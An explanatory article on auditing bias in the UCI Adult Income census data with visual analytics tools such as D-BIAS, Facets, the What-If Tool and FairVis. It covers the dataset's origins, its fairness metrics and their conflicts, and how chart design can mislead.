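# Visual analytics tools for auditing bias in tabular data: the Adult Income example

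## The Adult Income data and the measures of group fairness

Visual analytics is the analysis of data through interactive charts that recompute and redraw their contents when the analyst clicks or moves a slider. Researchers have built a number of these tools to look for bias in tabular data (rows and columns, with one row per person) and in the predictive models trained on it. An analyst can use them to compare how often men and women get the favourable prediction from a model, or to find a smaller group that the model works badly for.

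The usual test case is the Adult Income data, also called UCI Adult or Census Income. It is a table of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, with a label for whether each person's income exceeds $50,000. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fair machine learning and counted 118 uses of the Adult data, compared with 81 of the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida and 35 of a set of German loan files from the 1970s.

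### What the table holds

Each row describes one person who answered the survey. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the data, *Adult* (1996), lists fourteen attributes and the label.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| age | A whole number |
| sex | Female or Male |
| race | White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo, Other |
| marital-status | Seven values, among them never married, divorced and widowed |
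| relationship | Husband, wife, own child, other relative, not in family, unmarried |
| education | Sixteen levels, from preschool to doctorate |
| education-num | The education level as a number |
| occupation | Fourteen broad kinds of work, such as sales or craft and repair |
| workclass | Eight values: private employer, federal government, self-employed and so on |
| hours-per-week | A number |
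| capital-gain, capital-loss | Two columns of numbers |
| native-country | Forty-one values |
| fnlwgt | A number carried over from the survey, whose precise meaning is unclear |
| income (the label) | Above $50,000, or not |

Age, sex and race are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Other columns can carry information about them, and a column that does so is called a proxy. The relationship column is a proxy for sex, for example, because someone listed as "husband" is almost certainly a man. Deleting the sex column before training a model therefore does little good. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call that practice "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it as ineffective because other features can be used to predict the deleted attribute. The table also has missing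 values in the workclass, occupation and native country columns, and Fabris and colleagues put the share of rows affected at roughly 7%.

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated the table to the repository in 1996 as a general benchmark for learning algorithms, and fairness researchers adopted it later. The earliest fairness paper using it that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) know of, according to *Retiring Adult*, is a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it contains sensitive attributes. A much-cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues made the table popular. It proposed re-encoding people's records to satisfy a fairness condition while keeping as much of the original information as possible. The method became a standard baseline, and later authors compared their own work with it on the same data. Two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn,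 offer the table as a standard example, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as one of its two test sets.

The Adult Income data has some modest advantages for studying fairness, beyond being the habitual choice. It comes from real people, includes protected attributes, and has base rates that differ between groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which here means an income above $50,000. If the base rates were equal, there would be little conflict between most of the fairness measures below.

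### Earnings and decisions

The label in the Adult data records whether a respondent earned more than a threshold that was high for 1994. The data don't record any decisions about these people, such as a loan refused or a job offered. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, say that forecasting income "does not convey any discrimination itself". They treat the forecast as a stand-in for a bank's rating of an applicant's credit. That is a reasonable way to practise a method, but it makes the harm in a wrong prediction hypothetical, since a high earner misclassified as a low earner would lose a loan only if a bank used the prediction.

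It follows that a gap in the data and a gap in a model's predictions are different things. The first is a difference in what people earned, the second a difference in what a model answers. Besse and colleagues write each as a ratio, with Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction, and 1 for "above $50,000":

Gap in the data = P(Y = 1 | women) / P(Y = 1 | men)

Gap in the predictions = P(Ŷ = 1 | women) / P(Ŷ = 1 | men)

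The expression P(Y = 1 | women) is the share of women whose label is 1. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) demonstrates its tool on a random sample of 3,000 people from the table, 895 women and 2,105 men. In this sample, 12% of the women and 31% of the men earn above $50,000, so the ratio in the data is 0.12 / 0.31, or about 0.39. A model trained on the data might reproduce, reduce or increase that disparity. Besse and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio for the model's predictions with the ratio for the data. If the ratio for the predictions is lower, the model has reinforced the disparity.

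### From counts to fairness measures

All the common measures start from the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that counts people by predicted and actual outcome. With "above $50,000" as the positive outcome, a true positive (TP) is a high earner whom the model classifies as high, and a false negative (FN) is a high earner whom it classifies as low. A false positive (FP) is a low earner whom it classifies as high, and a true negative (TN) is a low earner whom it classifies as low. To compare groups, an analyst fills in one matrix for each group. In the formulas here, N is the number of people in the group.

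| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | Share who really are high earners |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | Share whom the model predicts to be high earners |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of high earners whom the model finds |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of low earners whom the model wrongly selects |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of selected people who really are high earners |
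| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Share of answers that are right |

Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal across groups, as in P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men). Analysts measure the distance from parity as a difference (one selection rate minus the other, 0 at parity) or as a ratio (one divided by the other, 1 at parity). The choice affects how large a disparity appears. Selection rates of 2% and 4% differ by two percentage points and have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 50% and 52% have the same difference but a ratio of 0.96. A common cut-off for the ratio is 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", which Besse and colleagues trace to a Californian employment commission in 1971.

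Demographic parity does not take the true label into account, which Hardt and colleagues consider a serious flaw for two reasons. First, a decision maker could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Second, a perfect model fails the test when base rates differ between groups. On the 3,000-person sample, perfect predictions would select 12% of the women and 31% of the men.

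Their alternative is equalized odds, the condition that true positive rates are equal across groups and false positive rates are equal too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, requires only equal true positive rates. Perfect predictions satisfy both. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, presents criticisms of equalized odds. When base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal means doing worse than necessary for some group. The chapter responds that the measure at least shows who is harmed by the mistakes. A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that equalized odds treats the label as the standard for who deserves a positive prediction, so matching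 error rates achieves nothing if the label itself reflects an injustice. On the Adult data, this would mean judging merit by what someone earned in 1994.

Precision matters to whoever acts on the prediction. Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, men), so a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct for women and men.

Calibration is the related idea for scores. Most models first compute a score R between 0 and 1, then answer "yes" if the score is above some threshold. The score is calibrated within groups if, for every value r and every group,

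P(Y = 1 | R = r, group) = r

If scores are calibrated within each group, 70% of women with a score of 0.7 are high earners, and so are 70% of men with that score. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often comes close to this without deliberate effort, as long as the model can infer group membership from its input columns. A good calibration chart is therefore weak evidence that anyone took care over fairness. Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision once a threshold turns scores into predictions, because the two groups' scores can be distributed differently above the threshold.

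### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between these conditions came to public notice through COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both statements were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with an identity that holds inside any group, where p is the base rate:

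FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates p, their false positive rates must also differ. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once precision was equal.

The same arithmetic applies to the Adult sample, where the base rates are 12% for women and 31% for men. A hypothetical model with a precision of 70% and a true positive rate of 60% for both sexes would have a false positive rate of 3.5% for women and 11.6% for men. No adjustment can close that gap without changing the precision or the true positive rate for at least one sex.

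Stated in full, the incompatibility is a set of results about pairs of measures. All of them assume that base rates differ, and each has conditions of its own:

- Demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold if the label is a yes-or-no one and the predictions carry any information about it.
- Equalized odds and equal precision cannot both hold if the model finds at least some true positives and also makes some false positives.
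- Calibration within groups cannot hold together with an identical distribution of scores in every group. No further condition is needed.

The first of these follows from the formula for a group's selection rate, TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their base rates. The selection rates are therefore equal only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR. In the latter case, the model selects high earners and low earners at the same rate, so its predictions are unrelated to income. The third holds because the average of a calibrated score within a group is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same scores.

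Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for scores. It concerns calibration within groups and two balance conditions. In the terms used here, the balance conditions require high earners to have the same average score in each group, and low earners to do so as well. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying them approximately requires prediction to be nearly perfect or the base rates to be nearly equal. The theorem applies whether the scores come from an algorithm or from human judgement.

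The conflict between equalized odds and equal precision applies to a single set of yes-or-no predictions. It does not rule out a calibrated score whose thresholded predictions satisfy equalized odds. Grazioso and colleagues also show that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold when there are three or more possible outcomes, under conditions they expect to be very rare in real data. The standard Adult label has only two values, so this exception does not apply to it.

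### A model that finds nobody

The conditions attached to the theorems leave room for a useless model, such as one that predicts "under $50,000" for everybody in the 3,000-person sample. This model is correct for about 88% of the women and 69% of the men, or about 75% of people overall, but it misses all of the roughly 760 high earners. The table compares it with perfect predictions and with an invented model that finds 60% of high earners and wrongly selects 10% of low earners in each group.

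| Women / men | Always "under $50,000" | Perfect predictions | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0% / 0% | 12% / 31% | 16% / 25.5% |
| True positive rate | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 60% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Precision | undefined | 100% / 100% | 45% / 73% |
| Accuracy | 88% / 69% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 81% |

The always-negative model satisfies demographic parity exactly under the difference measure, because both selection rates are zero. It also satisfies equalized odds exactly, a loophole that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge for any model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The ratio version of demographic parity and precision are both zero divided by zero, so a tool must leave these values blank or follow a convention.

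Accuracy is 19 points higher for women entirely because fewer women in the sample earn above $50,000. An analyst who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model treats men worse. The accuracy figures for women are also misleading because the always-negative model scores higher than the one that finds 60% of the high-earning women. The always-negative model's true positive rate is zero, which shows that it is useless, but the difference between the groups' true positive rates is also zero, which looks ideal. A chart of gaps is therefore hard to interpret unless the underlying rates are visible too.

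### What an analyst loads and what comes back

Most visual analytics tools spread these quantities over several linked views, which are charts of the same records connected so that a selection in one changes the others. The analyst loads a table with meaningful column names, specifies which column is the label, and picks the protected attribute to compare. Some tools also accept a trained model or its predictions, while others train a model themselves. Ghai and Mueller's D-BIAS first shows a diagram of the attributes, with arrows for presumed influences between them. Clicking the gender node draws a bar chart of the 895 women and 2,105 men, and clicking an arrow shows how the two attributes it connects vary together. To select a subgroup (people who share given values of one or more attributes, such as black women), the analyst opens a window with a small chart for every column and clicks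 the matching bars. Another button trains a model of the chosen type and displays a bar chart with two measures of predictive quality and five of fairness. Of those five, the parity difference is computed from the labels in the table, whereas the differences in accuracy and in the two error rates are computed from the model's predictions. Because the chart shows them side by side, the analyst has to know which bars describe people's incomes and which describe the model.

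## How the census extract was made and what its income threshold does

When Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi prepared the Adult Income data in the 1990s, they decided which survey respondents to keep, which measure of income to use and where to split it into two classes. Even a plain bar chart of people's incomes, made without a model, depends on these decisions. A visual tool starts from the finished table, so an analyst cannot use it to reverse these decisions.

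### Tracing the table to its source

The table's documentation attributes it to a "1994 Census database", which is too vague to identify the source because the US Census Bureau publishes several data products. Ding and colleagues traced the source using the documentation of a larger sister file, Census-Income (KDD), which Kohavi had also helped to create. The data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that supplies the official US unemployment figures. Once a year the survey adds a supplement with questions on subjects such as income, and the Adult table comes from the March 1994 supplement.

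They then rebuilt the table one column at a time, using the copy of the survey held by IPUMS, an archive of census and survey data. They searched its more than 400 variables by keyword for candidates and worked out by hand how the survey's codes translated into the values in the Adult table. They then looked for the survey record closest to each Adult row, and accepted a candidate only if every row had an exact match on that column and all the columns already accepted. Each added column makes an exact match harder, so matching 13 of the 15 columns (fourteen attributes and the label) is strong evidence that they had the right source.

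The native-country column matched only after they recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they could not determine why this was necessary. The fnlwgt column did not exactly match any of the survey's weight variables. The rebuilt table, which they call IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original, probably because Becker had used fnlwgt to select rows and they could not. The main advantage of IPUMS Adult is that it gives each person's income in dollars instead of a yes-or-no label.

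### Who is in the table

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists four conditions for inclusion: an age above 16, an adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1 and more than zero working hours a week. Becker meant them to produce "reasonably clean records", but Fabris and colleagues point out that they may also skew the sample. Most clearly, they exclude people who reported no working hours. Because a chart of the Adult data can compare the incomes only of women and men who work, it cannot show whether women are more likely to be out of work. Men make up 66.85% of the rows and women 33.15%.

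### Whose income the label records

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* page, the sister file's label uses each person's total income, while the Adult label uses adjusted gross income, so the two labels may behave differently. Adjusted gross income is a person's taxable income before tax, minus items such as retirement contributions and alimony payments. Someone with a salary of $52,000 who paid $3,000 into a retirement account could have an adjusted gross income of $49,000, and would then count as a low earner.

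According to IPUMS CPS, the part of the archive that covers this survey, the Census Bureau estimates this amount with a model that simulates tax returns. Interviewers did not ask respondents for it. The figures for capital gains and losses come from the same model. Fabris and colleagues describe the table's attributes as self-reported, but these columns evidently are not.

The tax measure may also help explain why husbands far outnumber wives in the table. The survey records both partners in a household, so their numbers should start out close to equal, and the conditions for inclusion must have removed many of the wives. The working-hours condition will have removed some, and the income condition might have removed others. The IPUMS CPS entry for adjusted gross income, *UH_AGI_A1*, covers all persons but includes the note "value is from tax filing unit head". If a couple filed jointly, and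 the survey file put the whole amount on the husband's record and zero on the wife's, the $100 minimum would have removed her record however much she earned.

The documentation does not confirm this explanation. The same entry could equally mean that both partners' records contain the head's amount, in which case both would pass the income threshold. Counting the working wives in the March 1994 file whose adjusted gross income is $100 or less could settle the matter. The Adult table alone cannot settle it, because it has no household identifier linking a husband to his wife.

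On either reading, a joint return would combine two people's incomes. Some husbands labelled as high earners may then have passed $50,000 only because their wives' incomes were included, and a chart comparing husbands with single men would partly compare two incomes with one.

### What the $50,000 threshold does

Ding and colleagues criticise the $50,000 threshold as extreme. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted attributes) reached 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% on Black people's records and 92.7% on women's.

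These figures are less impressive when compared with the always-negative model, whose accuracy roughly equals the threshold's percentile. They might otherwise look like unusually good news, because models often perform worse on disadvantaged groups.

| Group | Always "under $50,000" | Logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
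| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |

The regression has learned much less about which women and Black people earn a high income than the accuracy figures suggest. Fabris and colleagues give 93%, rather than 88%, as the accuracy of the constant answer for Black people. That is hard to reconcile with the percentile, and if it were right, the regression would be less accurate for Black people than the constant answer.

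The threshold also affects the size of the gap between women and men. Nearly everyone would be above a threshold of a few dollars and nearly no one above one of several million, so the difference between the groups is close to zero at both extremes and larger somewhere in between. About 11% of women in the table earn more than $50,000. Women are a third of the table and the overall share is 24%, so the share for men must be about 30%. The difference is 19 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.37. Now suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of women and 70% of men earned more than $20,000. The difference would be larger, at 25 points, but the ratio would be 0.64, which is closer to parity. Raising the threshold from $20,000 to $50,000 would therefore make the disparity look smaller when measured by the difference and larger when measured by the ratio.

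Ding and colleagues had incomes in dollars, so they could test how much the choice of threshold matters for trained models. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 (their appendix gives $72,000 as the upper end). At each threshold, they trained a gradient boosted model, which combines several small decision trees, and measured its accuracy and departures from demographic parity and equal opportunity. All three measures varied substantially with the threshold.

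They also applied three repairs intended to bring about demographic parity. One was Zemel and colleagues' method of re-encoding the records before training. Another built the fairness condition into the training, and the third adjusted the finished model's predictions for each group. How well each repair worked depended on the income threshold:

- Near $25,000, achieving parity cost considerably more accuracy than it did near $50,000. A repair that looks cheap on the standard Adult data may be expensive for the same people with a different threshold.
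- With the repair built into training, the departure from equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose, even though the repair was enforcing demographic parity throughout.
- At high thresholds, there were so few high earners that the estimates of equal opportunity became too uncertain to compare the methods properly.

The researchers tuned the re-encoding method's settings at the $50,000 threshold, so some of the variation in its results at other thresholds may come from poor tuning. However, the repair built into training ran on default settings, and its results were also sensitive to the threshold.

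### Counting rows and counting people

The column fnlwgt is a survey weight. The Current Population Survey samples people at different rates, because each state has its own sampling rate and the Census Bureau adds Hispanic households every March, so some records stand for more people than others. The addition came to about 2,500 interviewed households, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* states that analysts must use the sister file's weight column to draw conclusions about the population but should not give it to a classifier.

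The share of women above $50,000 can thus mean two things:

Share of rows = (number of women above $50,000) / (number of women)

Share of people = (sum of the weights of women above $50,000) / (sum of the weights of all women)

Suppose a table contains 100 women from a small state, each representing 500 people, and 100 from a large state, each representing 2,500. If 10 of the first group and 20 of the second are high earners, high earners make up 30 / 200, or 15%, of the rows. They make up (10 × 500 + 20 × 2,500) / 300,000, or about 18%, of the people represented. Weighting could change the men's share by a different amount or in the other direction, which would also change the gap between men and women.

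The bar chart of women and men in D-BIAS shows row counts. These are adequate for describing how a model performs on those records, but they don't support claims about American women in 1994. CDEI, a British government data ethics body, dropped fnlwgt in its guide to fairness methods because the column isn't relevant to the prediction. That is sensible when training a model, but without fnlwgt, row counts can't be converted into population estimates.

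If the column stays in, however, a model may pick up accidental patterns in it, and a tool that searches for similar records may treat two people as very different only because one lives in a more thinly sampled state.

Using the weights would not make the table represent the whole country either, because the people Becker's conditions excluded would still be missing.

### Missing answers and merged categories

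The missing values are mostly in two columns. Fabris and colleagues count 2,799 blanks for workclass and 2,809 for occupation. Many analysts delete the incomplete rows, which leaves 45,222 people and raises the share of high earners from 23.9% to 24.8%. This small rise implies that only about 13% of the deleted people were high earners, roughly half the rate among those who remain.

Deleting incomplete rows can also affect fairness measures. In *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) removed values from three popular datasets, one of them about income. The blanks appeared either at random or with a frequency that depended on the protected attribute or on the missing value itself. They then either deleted the incomplete rows or filled the blanks by one of three simple methods. On average, deletion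 produced the smallest gaps between groups, while the pattern of missing values made no significant difference.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. Fernando and colleagues (2021) found the smallest differences in selection rates among incomplete rows and concluded that those rows were fairer. Bhatti and colleagues themselves object that favourable outcomes may be rare for both groups in such rows, which leaves little room for a difference. Given the 13% figure, this is a realistic concern for the Adult data.

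The blanks in the table are only those left after earlier processing. When respondents did not answer the survey's income questions, the Census Bureau filled in answers from other respondents with similar demographic and economic characteristics. People also tend to under-report their income in household surveys, a common concern of the Bureau according to Fabris and colleagues. If one group under-reports more than another, the recorded income gap between them will differ from the real one. The Bureau also capped recorded capital gains at $99,999 to make wealthy respondents harder to identify.

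Merged categories limit the comparisons an analyst can make. The value "Asian-Pac-Islander" puts people of Japanese, Indian and Samoan descent in one group, so no chart can show a disparity between them. "Other" covers everyone outside the four named races, but makes up only 0.83% of the table, or about 400 people. The table omits Hispanic origin, although the survey recorded it and enlarged its sample to measure the Hispanic population more reliably. An analyst can use the native-country column to find people born in Mexico, but not Hispanic people born in Texas.

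Fabris and colleagues credit the Census Bureau with designing the sample to represent the country, training and paying its interviewers, and obtaining respondents' consent. Their main criticism is that the prediction task is contrived, since it is hard to see who would benefit from predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. They advise against drawing broad conclusions from experiments on this dataset alone.

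### Newer data and continued use of the old table

Ding and colleagues released their critique with a replacement, a software package called folktables. It prepares data from the American Community Survey, a much larger, mandatory census survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. The package offers five prediction tasks, on income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and travel time to work. Each is available for every state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task, ACSIncome, is the direct successor to the Adult data.

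| | Adult Income data | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1994 | 2018 (2014 to 2017 also available) |
| Records | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Attributes | 14 | 10 |
| Income measure | Adjusted gross income | Person's total income |
| Threshold | Fixed at $50,000 | $50,000, but adjustable |
| Share at or below $50,000 | 76% | 63% |
| Race categories | 5 | 9 |

ACSIncome has similar conditions for inclusion, so it still excludes people without working hours. But it removes the uncertainty about joint tax returns, because the label depends on the person's own total income. The same $50,000 threshold is also less extreme than it was in 1994.

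The disparities persisted in the newer data. A model trained on the rebuilt 1994 data correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. On ACSIncome, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to persistent social inequality and to the impossibility of predicting income perfectly from such attributes. Collecting more records doesn't remove such errors.

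Separate data for each state made it possible to test whether results carry over from one place to another, which is impossible with the Adult table because it has no column for state. The results varied widely. Re-encoding the records reduced the departure from demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the predictions for each group reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A model that satisfied parity in the state it was trained on could violate parity elsewhere. Results were steadier over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on data from later years, up to 2018, but its departure from parity barely changed.

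They also compared a single national model with separate models for each state, measuring parity as the selection rate for white people minus the rate for Black people. Before any adjustment, the difference was 17.7 points for the national model and 16.9 for the state models combined. Adjusting the predictions brought both differences close to zero, and the state models were then slightly more accurate (80.2% versus 79.2%). Someone auditing a national system would therefore need to decide whether to require parity nationally or within each state, a choice they would not discover from the Adult data.

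ACSIncome has only partly replaced the older Adult table. The developers of the fairness package Fairlearn present it as an improved alternative in their *ACSIncome* documentation, but researchers, including Grazioso and colleagues, still use the older table. Fabris and colleagues counted that table's uses only up to June 2021, and recent examples are not enough to show whether its share of the research has fallen since then.

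Some researchers now use the two datasets together. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) examines how anonymising records affects fairness, and tests models on Adult, ACSIncome and COMPAS. One experiment changes the threshold that divides positive from negative outcomes. The standard Adult table does not allow this because its label is already split at $50,000.

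## Charts that compare outcomes between groups

An analyst who opens the Adult Income data in a visual tool usually sees single columns first, then combinations of columns, and then a model's error rates by group. The charts at these stages represent people differently, as lengths, areas or positions, and any of them can mislead even when its numbers are correct.

### Histograms of single columns

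A histogram divides a column's values into ranges, or bins, and draws a bar for each one. The bar's height shows the number of people in the bin. For a column of categories, such as race, each category has its own bar.

*Facets* (Wexler, 2017) introduced a free Google tool with two parts. Facets Overview draws a histogram for every column and prints summary statistics beside it, with suspicious ones in red. Facets Dive arranges individual records by whichever columns the analyst chooses. Overview can also plot two files on the same chart. On the census data, this exposed an error in the test file, whose labels end with a full stop ("<=50K." instead of "<=50K"). Anyone who trained a model on one file and tested it on the other would have misjudged its performance.

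The What-If Tool, a later Google program for probing trained models, includes both parts of Facets. *Exploring Features Overview To Identify Biases*, a tutorial from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), uses the histogram for sex to show that men outnumber women by more than two to one. It warns that this could bias a model, since the real ratio is close to one to one. The imbalance came partly from the rule that kept only people with working hours, but the histogram cannot show this.

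The width of the bins affects what an analyst notices. The What-If Tool starts with ten bins of equal width (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, *The What-If Tool*, 2019), but the analyst can change the number in the main data view. Weekly hours run from 1 to 99, so each of the default bins is 9.8 hours wide. PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* reports that the bin for 31 to 40 hours holds the most people, with a smaller bump at 50 to 59. The fullest bin therefore mixes people on a standard 40-hour week with people who work 31 hours. The bump may depend on where the bins start. The sixth bin begins at 1 + 5 × 9.8 = 50, so it includes everyone who gave the round answer of 50. If the bins began an hour later, those people would move one bar to the left and the bump might disappear.

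Capital gains are harder to chart because about 90% of the values are zero. The rest go up to $100,000, so each bin is $10,000 wide, and the first bar combines people who had no gains with people who had gains of a few thousand dollars. In PAIR's walkthrough, the model's average score for high income passed 0.5 at a gain of only about $1,000, so the change that mattered most to the predictions happened inside that first bar. Facets Overview can also draw deciles, which split people into ten equally large groups by value. For capital gains, about nine of the ten groups would be at zero, which would make it obvious that most people had no gains.

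The vertical axis can mislead too. According to Google's *facets-overview 1.1.1* (2023), the documentation for the software package, one checkbox switches this axis to a logarithmic scale. This makes rare values visible, such as countries from which the table includes few immigrants, but it also makes large differences look smaller. In PAIR's test sample of about 3,300 men and 1,700 women, the women's bar is about half as long as the men's on an ordinary axis, but 92% as long on a logarithmic axis that starts at 1.

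Another checkbox replaces counts with percentages, but only when the chart compares two or more datasets. An analyst could load women and men as separate tables and use the checkbox to compare them. In a chart of counts, men's bars will be taller in most bins because there are twice as many men. The package can also draw weighted charts if the analyst supplies a weight column. With fnlwgt as the weight, the analyst could switch between counting rows and estimating numbers of people.

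*FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that compares a model's performance across subgroups. When the analyst selects a subgroup, the tool draws that subgroup's histogram over the one for the whole table. This can help explain why the model performs poorly on the subgroup. Suppose all the white men in a dataset were married, had a high-school education and came from the United States, and half of them were high earners. A model with only these columns could not tell the high earners from the others.

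### Bars split by a second attribute

The What-If Tool's data view uses Facets Dive to draw every person as a dot. PAIR's *How to*, a guide to this view, describes menus that bin the dots horizontally and vertically and set their colour. If an analyst bins by sex and colours by income, the dots form two bars, each in two colours. Binning in both directions produces a two-way histogram, a grid of cells filled with dots. If the dots are binned by the true label in one direction and the model's prediction in the other, the grid is a confusion matrix.

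Two-way histograms are useful for checking whether a pattern in one column varies with another. Wexler demonstrated this with all 16,281 people in the Adult test file, arranged by age and marital status and coloured by relationship. PAIR's walkthrough uses the same two columns but colours the dots by the model's prediction. It shows that the proportion of never-married people falls with age, that the proportion of widowed people rises, and that the model mostly predicts low incomes for young people who have never married.

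A blue dot in this chart is a person predicted to be a high earner. Colouring the dots by label instead would produce a similar-looking chart of actual incomes, so an analyst has to remember which of the two the colour shows.

Differences in cell size can also confuse readers. For example, a cell of 400 married people with 100 blue dots would contain far more blue than a cell of 20 divorced people with 10 blue dots, but its rate would be 25%, compared with 50% for the divorced group. The chart is good for seeing how many people each combination contains. To compare rates, the analyst needs bars of equal height divided by percentage, or the percentages themselves.

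### Which way a percentage runs

Percentages bring a choice of their own, because the analyst can take them within each sex or within each income class. The 3,000-person sample that Ghai and Mueller used for D-BIAS shows how much this matters. Applying their percentages to the numbers of women and men gives these approximate counts:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 107 | 653 | 760 |
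| $50,000 or less | 788 | 1,452 | 2,240 |
| Total | 895 | 2,105 | 3,000 |

A chart with a bar for each sex and the high earners shaded would show that 12% of women (107 of 895) and 31% of men (653 of 2,105) are high earners, a ratio of 2.6 to one. A chart with a bar for each income class and the women shaded would show that women are 14% of high earners (107 of 760) and men 86%, a ratio of six to one. Both charts are correct, but the disparity looks much larger in the second.

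The second chart shows about six times as many men as women among high earners because men are 2.6 times as likely to be high earners and the sample has 2.35 times as many men, and multiplying these gives about six. If the sample had 1,500 women and 1,500 men, with each group's rate of high earners unchanged, the first chart would stay the same, but women would be 28% of high earners instead of 14%. The right comparison for the 14% is therefore women's 30% share of the sample, not 50%.

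Demographic parity compares the rate of positive predictions in each group, so checking it requires a chart with a bar for each sex. The What-If Tool draws this chart when the data is binned by sex and coloured by prediction. It's easy to swap the two columns by accident, which gives a bar for each prediction, coloured by sex.

PAIR's walkthrough of the tool reports that its model is wrong about 18% of the time, with 10% false positives and 8% false negatives. These are percentages of all records. Since only about 24% of people in the Adult data are high earners, 8% false negatives would mean that the model misses about a third of them.

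### Small multiples

Small multiples repeat one chart for each group. PAIR's walkthrough draws a scatterplot for each marital status, with age on the horizontal axis and the model's score on the vertical. Analysts can use these plots to see whether scores rise with age in every group or only in some. The panel for people married to a civilian spouse has the most even mix of high and low predictions, while the model predicts low incomes for most people in the other panels. This panel also has the most points, and the sparser ones give much less evidence about any pattern.

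Comparing panels by eye works only if they have the same axes. In the What-If Tool, a scatterplot's axes run from the lowest to the highest value of the chosen column, so they change with the data. If an analyst loads the data for women and men in separate sessions, a dot at the top of the chart could mean a score of 0.8 for women and 1.0 for men. A single extreme value, such as a capital gain of $100,000, can also squeeze everyone else's dots into a narrow band.

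A cropped axis is especially misleading in a bar chart, because people judge bars by their length. If the axis started at 10%, the bars for women (12%) and men (31%) would be 2 and 21 units long, so a ratio of 2.6 to one would look like more than ten to one.

### Strip plots for many subgroups and measures

Split bars become unwieldy when an analyst wants to compare a dozen subgroups on several measures. FairVis gives each measure its own strip, a single axis on which every subgroup is a short line at its value. The strip also marks the average for the whole dataset. When the analyst points at a subgroup's line, FairVis highlights that subgroup on every strip, so it's easy to see that a subgroup with good accuracy has poor recall, for example. (Recall is another name for the true positive rate.)

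Cabrera and colleagues considered a scatterplot matrix, a grid that plots every measure against every other. They rejected it for three reasons:

- All the measures come from the same four counts in the confusion matrix, so many of the patterns between them are just arithmetic.
- They investigated the outliers in such plots and found that these did not consistently correspond to interesting subgroups.
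- A matrix shows each measure several times, while the strips show it once.

The strips get crowded when there are many subgroups, so FairVis has a slider that hides subgroups below a chosen size. It can also suggest subgroups for the analyst to inspect.

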